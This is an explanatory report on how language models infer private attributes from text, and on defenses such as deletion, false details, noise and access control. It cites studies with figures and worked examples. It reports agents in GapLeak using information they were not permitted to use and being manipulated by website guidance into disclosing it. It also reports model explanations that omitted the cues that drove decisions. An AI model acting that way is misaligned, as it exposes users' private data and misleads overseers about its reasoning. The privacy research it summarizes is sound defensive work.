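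Testing a model on unseen text rules out only memory of that text. In one video's transcript, the masking left a mention of the "I Love NY" gift shop and a description of giant billboards and crowds. The transcript was new to the model, but the model had learned about New York from many other documents, just as GPT-4 had learned where drivers make hook turns. To test for a memorized association, an editor can give the model only the suspected trigger. If that phrase produces the answer, the model is recalling it. Ochs and Habernal did something close to this with one of the celebrity biographies, and ChatGPT supplied the missing details from a few keywords. Comparing results from before and after the model's training cutoff, as the studies of company news did, tests for memory of events.

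Ochs and Habernal conclude that only private data can settle how well redaction works. They asked their university's ethics board for permission to use leaked documents, and the board refused. They don't accept synthetic texts as a substitute, partly because the model that writes the texts and the model that attacks them may favor the same names and phrases. RAT-Bench is open to this objection because GPT-4.1 both wrote and attacked its texts. But Ochs and Habernal's case against earlier attacks is stronger for some than for others. A model that could have remembered an answer didn't necessarily do so, and their own results suggest that some attacks would succeed without memory.

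### Tracing an answer to training documents

Researchers with access to a model's weights and training data can study memory more directly by asking which documents made an answer more probable. The exact method would be to remove one document, train the model again and compare, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For an answer and a document, the estimate is

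**g**ᵀ H⁻¹ **d**.

Here **g** is the gradient of the model's loss on the answer, or how that loss changes as each weight changes. **d** is the same gradient for the document, and H is the matrix of curvatures. The score is high if weight changes that help the model predict the document also help it produce the answer. Dividing by the curvature emphasizes directions in which one document can move the weights a long way.

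In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues computed such scores for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model they used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions that required simple mathematics, such as (7 − 4) × 7. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer and searched the top 500 for that answer.

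| | 7B model | 35B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

The larger model's figure for facts may be lower because its questions were more obscure. Missing documents alone don't explain the low figures for reasoning. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but those documents had little influence.

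The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed how to do the calculation. For questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included code or mathematics for computing a slope in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others, even though the numbers were different. Each factual question mostly had its own influential documents.

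This supports the distinction between a memorized association and a general skill. If a model's knowledge of Claire's city comes from documents about Claire, a developer can remove those documents and keep the ones from which the model learns to combine hints. The weight edit by Merullo and colleagues also supports this distinction, because it removed recitation but left most reasoning intact.

Ruis and colleagues found that, for the larger model, the influence on factual answers was slightly more spread out across training documents than the influence on reasoning, though they had expected it to be concentrated in a few. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it. If so, a memorized fact can have many redundant sources in the training data even when a single cue in the input triggers it.

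The study also used only a sample of the training data, 5 million documents, which may leave out very influential ones. The researchers think these are unlikely to reverse the result, but they can't rule it out. The scores rest on several approximations, cover only some of the weights, and ignore the later training that taught the models to follow instructions. In a smaller check of the method, the researchers removed high-scoring documents from the data for a model's later training, and accuracy fell more than when they removed random documents. They did not remove any pretraining documents and train again.

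The reasoning questions also differed greatly from the inferences discussed here. Calculating a slope means applying a fixed rule, whereas guessing a city from a tram line and a market day requires judging uncertain evidence. Ruis and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to other kinds of reasoning.

### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking the model which cue it used is a quick way to get a list of cues to test. In experiments by Staab and colleagues, a rewriting model hid more facts when it was given the guesser's explanations, so those explanations must often have pointed to real evidence.

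An explanation can be convincing without being true. DeYoung and colleagues call an explanation plausible if people agree with it and faithful if it identifies what the model relied on. On film reviews, they compared two ways of ranking the words that mattered to a model. One used the model's attention weights, which control how strongly it draws on each word, and the other tested many altered copies of a review. The attention weights agreed better with the passages people had marked (0.42 against 0.28 on a scale up to 1), but deleting the words picked by the other method lowered the model's confidence more (0.19 against 0.13). Attention weights are not written explanations, but the result shows that agreement with human judgment is a poor test of what a model used.

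A model's written explanation can leave out a cue that affected its answer. Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations did not mention race or gender even when changing one of them had reversed its hiring decision. An explanation can also cite evidence that was not in the text, as when GPT-4 quoted the name Madonna, which had been masked. Even an accurate explanation may not include everything an editor needs to remove, because a model that cites a stated age may also be able to calculate it from other details.

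The travel-video study shows how easy it is to rely too much on such explanations. Ochs and Habernal had the attacking model list the hints it found in each transcript, and used these lists to explain why the masking had failed. For the New York video, the list included the gift shop, the billboards, a Japanese film and a sweet smell like chocolate. The gift shop is a likely cause because its name contains "NY". But the researchers did not report deleting it and asking the model again, so we don't know whether it was necessary.

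### An order for the tests

An editor or developer can run the cheap tests first and stop as soon as one of them settles the question.

1. Define the conclusion, the model and the confidence at which someone would act on the answer. Then measure the base rate. If guessing at the base rate already gives the right answer, no deletion will hide it.

2. Search the text for every mention of the fact, including misspellings, abbreviations and other languages, and ask the model for its reasons to find more candidates. If a plain statement is still readable, a correct guess shows only that the removal is unfinished.

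3. Replace each candidate with neutral words, one at a time, and replace random passages of the same length as a control. If one replacement brings accuracy down to the base rate and the control does not, that cue is dominant for this model. If accuracy stops partway, the cue is strong but other cues support the same conclusion.

4. If no single replacement has much effect, test each cue alone and then remove cues in sequence. A sudden drop after a few removals indicates redundant cues, which an editor can list and delete. A long, gradual decline in the same text indicates a diffuse inference.

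5. Give the model the strongest cue with no other text. If a name or phrase is enough, but doesn't state the answer, the model is recalling a memorized association, and deleting the phrase protects only this text. If the model may have read the text itself in training, repeat the earlier steps on similar texts that it can't have seen.

6. Run the edited text through the strongest models available, with several prompts and with web search if an adversary would have it. Failure by all of them supports a claim about those models and prompts, but not about later ones.

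7. If someone could train a new model on texts edited in the same way, train one and test it on new edited texts. A fall to the base rate here supports the broader claim that the edited data no longer contain the information in a form that this type of model can learn.

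## Choosing between removal and other defenses

A test can show that "I live in Lyon" is the dominant cue in Claire's comments, but not whether she should delete it. That also depends on whether a comment still serves its purpose without mentioning the city.

Whether removing a cue stops an inference is therefore a separate question from whether the intended task needs the cue. All four combinations of answers occur, though people often treat them as one question.

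| Does removal stop the inference? | Does the task need the cue? | Example | Defense to try first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Claire's city in a comment about knife steel | Delete it |
| Yes | Yes | Claire's city in a request for a nearby shop | Make it coarser, or ask in private |
| No | No | Marion's old comments, when she asks an assistant to convert a recipe to grams | Keep the comments out of the prompt |
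| No | Yes | A scientist's description of her project in an interview about her work | Limit who can read it |

Interviews are the hardest case. When Wen and Li masked the named entities in interview transcripts, models still identified people from ordinary phrasing, such as a role mentioned with a project and a time span. Researchers who study how people work need those details.

*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) gives an example of the easiest case. A model inferred from the phrase "uni days" alone that a writer had a bachelor's degree, and changing that phrase was enough to hide the degree. One of the editing models also paraphrased the rest of the sentence, which made the text less useful and hid nothing more.

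Removal works when an inference rests mainly on one cue or memorized fact, but it can also hurt the model's performance. Masking company names also removed information that helped a model forecast credit downgrades, and the weight edit that stopped a model from reciting memorized text made its arithmetic worse.

Some tools score the need for a detail separately from its sensitivity. In *Minim*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a filter that runs on the user's device and gives each screen element one score for sensitivity and another for how much the current task needs it. The filter keeps private notifications unrelated to the task from reaching an agent on a remote server. Neither score measures whether removing an element stops an inference, because the rest of the screen may reveal the same fact.

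Users can also test which details a model needs by deleting some and comparing the answers. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a search for the least revealing version of a prompt that still gets a good answer. The search reached a redaction rate of 85.7% with GPT-5 and lower rates with smaller open models. Asking a model what it needs works less well. Models tended to make details vaguer when they could have removed more of them, so the prompts still revealed too much.

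### Making a detail coarser

Claire could write "I live in France", which is enough for someone to recommend a brand of flour. But on the forum where 10% of posters live in Lyon and another 10% live elsewhere in France, this still raises the probability that she lives in Lyon from 10% to 50%. Coarsening, or making a detail less specific, suits an inference that rests mainly on one cue when the task needs only part of that cue. When an inference rests on many small hints, an editor has to coarsen all of them, and a rewriting tool misses facts that its list of attributes leaves out.

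Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, tested an editing method that finds the words a model attends to most, has a model explain step by step how it would infer the attribute, and rewrites the passages involved. Accuracy at guessing location fell from 73.6% to 6.9%, and accuracy at guessing gender fell from 79.3% to 52.8%, which may be no better than chance. Accuracy at guessing income fell only from 51.3% to 41.3%, though some of the remaining correct guesses will be luck because there are so few income classes.

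Paudel, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Sanitization or Deception?*, also found income harder to hide than gender. They speculate that income cues come from a person's lifestyle and job, which an editor can't obscure without changing the meaning. Elsewhere, though, they describe income cues as comparatively explicit.

More thorough editing also does more damage to the text. With GPT-3.5 as the editor, a guesser was right 26.9% of the time after editing with Yan and colleagues' method, compared with 37.1% after Staab and colleagues' rewriting loop. But Yan and colleagues' method scored only 80.8 for preserving meaning, staying readable and not inventing content, while the loop scored 91.7.

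### Replacing a detail with a false one

An editor can also insert misleading cues. In *IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2025), the user chooses a false value, such as a different age, or lets the program pick one at random. The method then works like the rewriting loop of Staab and colleagues, except that each rewrite suggests the false value instead of only hiding the true one. It stops as soon as the guess is wrong, which took only one rewrite for more than 80% of the texts.

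The table compares this with other treatments of the same 525 synthetic conversations. Another model's judgment of the text supplied the utility scores.

| Treatment | Attacker correct | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.2% | 100 |
| Rewriting loop of Staab and colleagues | 43.2% | 98.8 |
| False values | 7.2% | 92.2 |
| Weaker random noise | 62.5% | 91.9 |
| Stronger random noise | 27.8% | 39.1 |

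The 7.2% is probably too low, because the same small model, Phi-3-small, seems to have done both the rewriting and the attacking. When other models did the rewriting, the attacker was right 13.5% to 15.4% of the time. On 196 real Reddit posts, false values reduced the attacker's accuracy from 73.0% to 12.8%, with a utility score of 87.5. The judge lowered the utility scores because it counted the inserted cues as hallucinations, but Frikha and colleagues argue that the writer wants those cues there.

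Substitution can work against diffuse inferences because one strong false cue can outweigh many weak true ones. Marion's twelve hints multiply the odds of Lyon by 825. If she also falsely says she lives in Lille, and that statement counts as strongly against Lyon as Claire's statement counts for it, the probability of Lyon falls from 98.9% to 31%. This works only if the reader believes the statement, and several of the models that Wen and Li tested dismissed such contradictions as errors.

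Targeted deletion worked about as well in that study. Wen and Li trained a small model to find the kinds of phrases that attackers had relied on. Deleting the phrases it marked lowered the attackers' average accuracy to 35.1%, within a percentage point of the result from adding false details. The deletions changed about three times as many characters, but they added nothing untrue. For an interview that researchers will analyze, avoiding false information probably matters more than keeping the edits short.

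### Adding noise

Noise methods change a text at random. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) describes differential privacy for text as a limit on how well anyone can tell different people's texts apart, set by a number called the privacy budget, ε. No output can be more than e^ε times as likely for one original text as for another, so ε is also the largest weight of evidence (the natural logarithm of that ratio) that an output can provide.

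Claire's statement has a weight of 5.3. The noise methods in the table had budgets of 2,500 and 1,000, which guarantee practically nothing. Any protection they gave came from the damage the noise happened to do to the text, and at 1,000 the noise had already destroyed the text's meaning. A budget low enough to guarantee anything useful would require even more noise.

Adding noise suits statistics about many people, where random errors largely cancel out. It's a poor choice for a single comment with one dominant cue, because deleting that cue protects the writer better and leaves the other words unchanged.

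### Hiding a fact and misleading the reader

Replacing a cue with a false detail can reduce an adversary's accuracy as much as deleting the cue, but it can also leave the adversary confident in a wrong answer. Paudel and colleagues argue that lower accuracy protects privacy only if the adversary's confidence also falls. In their example, a post announcing a "first baby child" suggests that the writer is 25 to 30. Deleting the phrase widens the plausible range to 25 to 40. Replacing it with a mention of the writer's mid-term exams makes the adversary confident that the writer is about 21.

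They measure the two effects separately, for each topic of conversation, and then average over topics:

leakage = log₂(accuracy ÷ accuracy of the best guess from the topic alone)

confidence boost = log₂(stated confidence ÷ accuracy of the best guess from the topic alone)

Suppose half of the people who post on a topic are women. After a good deletion, an adversary guessing a poster's gender is right half the time and 50% confident, so leakage and confidence boost are both zero. After a misleading rewrite, the adversary might be right 25% of the time but 90% confident, which gives a leakage of −1 and a confidence boost of 0.85.

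Paudel and colleagues had three models rewrite synthetic conversations, once to hide an attribute and once to mislead an adversary, another language model, about it. Hiding the attribute lowered the adversary's accuracy and confidence. Misleading lowered accuracy further, but confidence generally stayed higher than after hiding. The evidence that misleading text raises confidence is weaker than Paudel and colleagues claim, because at one point they treat the lack of a significant fall as proof of a rise. The confidence scores are also only the adversary's own ratings of its guesses.

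Accuracy alone can show that readers were misled about gender, because 25% is well below the base rate of 50%. Someone who knew about the rewriting could reverse the guesses and be right 75% of the time. For a city, the base rate is often close to zero, so a reader who has no idea and one who is sure of the wrong city have about the same accuracy and differ only in confidence.

Frikha and colleagues count a confident wrong guess as a success, but Paudel and colleagues count it as a failure. Whether a wrong guess does harm depends on who acts on it. If it sends a stalker to Lille, Claire is safer, but another food writer who lives there may not be. When agents in Wen and Li's study had the right person in their search results but settled on a different answer, 81.6% of those answers named a specific wrong person. A false age can also harm the writer, such as when a health service uses it to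 decide which advice to send. Deletion avoids both problems, so it's better when it works.

### Telling a model to keep a secret

A developer can tell a model not to infer or disclose something instead of changing the text, but this leaves all the evidence in place. It suits cases where the task requires the cue and the developer controls every model that receives it.

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a random number and told them to keep it secret. Every model refused to state the number, but most of the models' answers to harmless requests contained information about it. An observer who had studied the same model beforehand could recover short numbers far more often than by guessing. The researchers think this happens because a model told to protect a number also avoids it in unrelated answers.

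Firmer instructions made the leak worse in some models. Other numbers in the context, which the instruction did not cover, stayed hidden. Two of the eight models revealed nothing measurable about longer secrets. The observer also has to know the secret's length and which model holds it, so the result doesn't mean that anyone can extract a number from any chatbot.

Leaving a random number out of the model's context removes the only source of the leak, which an instruction not to reveal the number doesn't do. If the task needs the number, to fill in a form, for instance, an ordinary program can insert it after the model finishes writing.

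Yan and colleagues added text to a post to make models outside the writer's control refuse to guess the writer's attributes. This addition alone reduced accuracy to below 7% on the open models they report, but some other models kept guessing after an initial refusal. The cues also remain in the post, so a human reader or an unaffected model can still use them.

### What an assistant's messages reveal

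When a personal assistant writes to someone on a user's behalf, the recipient may infer things the user never meant to share. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave assistants the memories of ten invented people. Each memory included three records indicating one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, a religion or financial trouble. The assistant then answered a routine message, usually about lodging, travel or a meal.

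Another model read the reply and guessed up to three times at the sender's private attributes. The researchers counted only tasks that didn't need the sensitive records, and subtracted the rate of correct guesses when those records were absent. The table gives the results when the assistant's prompt included an instruction not to overshare.

| Assistant | Reply named the attribute | Recipient guessed it |
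| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The researchers generated five replies per case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the attribute, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. The instruction still lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's leak rate, which was 40.8% without it, and reduced task completion only from 95.1% to 94.8%. More reasoning did not consistently reduce leaks further.

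Some of these leaks came from a single plain cue. A reply counted as naming the attribute only if it contained a listed word, such as "diabetes" or "Jewish", so mentions of carrying insulin or keeping kosher did not count, though either phrase almost states the attribute. A final check could delete such phrases. Insomnia is harder to hide this way if the assistant asks for a quiet room, blackout curtains and no caffeine after three, because the requests suggest it together.

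Deleting the attribute's name from the memory barely helped. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the recipient's first guess was right in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% when most of the records included the name. A tax record without the word "diabetes" still listed insulin and glucose monitors, so the name was redundant.

Leaving out all three records stops the leak in this experiment because leakage is defined as the increase over replies written without them. It might work less well on a real user's memory, where other entries can indicate the same attribute. Huang and colleagues propose filtering out memories that the task doesn't need, but they have not tested a filter. The filter would also keep the assistant from asking for a refrigerator for the insulin. They suggest that an assistant with the records could ask whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medication, and get the user's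 approval before sending anything that might still reveal the condition.

### Restricting access

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) distinguishes two ways to restrict access. Access control limits who can see which data. Information-flow control labels data and limits where it can go, even after a program combines it with other data. Both suit diffuse inferences because nobody has to find the cues. Marion can make her comments visible only to forum members without working out which ones give away her city.

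Removing information also takes it away from people and programs with good reasons to use it, and agents may look for it elsewhere. *GapLeak* (2026) tested six models as web agents, which operate websites for a user. When the agents lacked information, they tended to take it from sources they had no permission to use, and manipulated guidance on a website then led them to disclose it. Instructing the agents to use as little information as possible only partly reduced the disclosures, and the agents completed fewer tasks. Checking what an agent was about to submit prevented most of the unauthorized disclosures without lowering task completion further. A restriction is therefore more reliable if a separate program enforces it.

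### A worked decision

Suppose, using invented figures, a hostile reader who correctly guesses a poster's city does 1,000 points of harm, and such a reader sees the poster's public comments in 10% of years. Showing the comments only to members reduces this to 2%, but the poster loses 40 points a year because fewer cooks reply.

Deleting Claire's sentence loses 1 point because her comments make sense without it. Deleting a hint from one of Marion's comments loses 7 points because she writes about her market, her bakery and her trips across town, so the deletion often spoils the comment. The expected harm is the chance of a hostile reader, times the probability that the reader gets the city right, times 1,000. The probabilities come from the earlier examples.

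| Defense | Expected harm | Utility loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claire, none | 98.8 | 0 | 98.8 |
| Claire, delete the sentence | 29.2 | 1 | 30.2 |
| Claire, members only | 19.8 | 40 | 59.8 |
| Marion, none | 98.9 | 0 | 98.9 |
| Marion, delete one hint | 98.1 | 7 | 105.1 |
| Marion, delete all twelve | 10.0 | 84 | 94.0 |
| Marion, members only | 19.8 | 40 | 59.8 |

Claire should delete the sentence. Doing both would reduce her expected harm to 5.8 points, but the total would be 46.8. Marion should restrict access. Deleting one hint would leave her worse off than doing nothing, and even eleven deletions, the best number for her, would give a total of 93.3.

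Claire's choice depends on the penalty for each defense as well as on dominance. If she needs recommendations for nearby shops, the penalty for deleting her city might be 50 points instead of 1. The deletion would work as well as before, but its total would be 79.2, so she should restrict access instead. If the penalty for restricting access were only 5 points, that would be the better choice even when her city is useless to her readers.

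### How long a removal lasts

Claire's decision can change when a better model comes out. The more knowledgeable model from the earlier example gives each of her five remaining hints a ratio of 2 instead of 1.3, which raises the total for deletion from 30 points to 79. Restricting access still has a total of about 60, which is now the lower of the two, so it becomes the better choice. The switch happens at a ratio of about 1.67.

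Models do differ this much. On the masked transcripts in Wen and Li's study, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, named 26.6% of the people. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, named 69.2% with reasoning switched off and 79.0% at its highest reasoning setting. The models' sizes may explain part of the gap, and at least one attacker had identified each of these transcripts before masking. Even so, a developer who tested the masking only on the older model would have greatly underestimated the risk a year later.

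New outside information can also undo a removal. If a scientist describes unpublished work in an interview, the interview may be anonymous only until the paper comes out. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 anonymized interviews with professionals. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used ordinary models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to particular publications. Wen and Li later searched all 1,250 and found 43 matches that passed their checks, though the dataset contains no names to confirm them.

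Removal can be worthwhile even if it will eventually fail, because it raises the cost of each correct guess and makes guesses less certain. At $2 per attempt, within the range that Lermen and colleagues paid, an attacker who is right 67% of the time pays about $3 per correct name. If removal reduces the success rate to 10%, the price rises to $20, and the attacker also has to sort the correct names from many wrong ones. This may discourage someone who wants to profile a whole forum, but probably not someone looking for Claire in particular.

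Re-testing is due whenever a developer retrains the model, a clearly stronger one comes out, or likely adversaries gain a new tool such as web search. It's also due when new information about the person appears online or the writer posts more comments. Using the same texts and questions each time makes the results comparable.

A failed test is most useful while the writer can still change the text. Claire can edit a forum comment, unless someone has already copied it, but nobody can recall a dataset that thousands of people have downloaded. Text for permanent release therefore needs a wider margin of safety. Removing the bakery from Ines's comments still leaves a 47% probability of Lyon, which is too high for an archive that she can't edit later.
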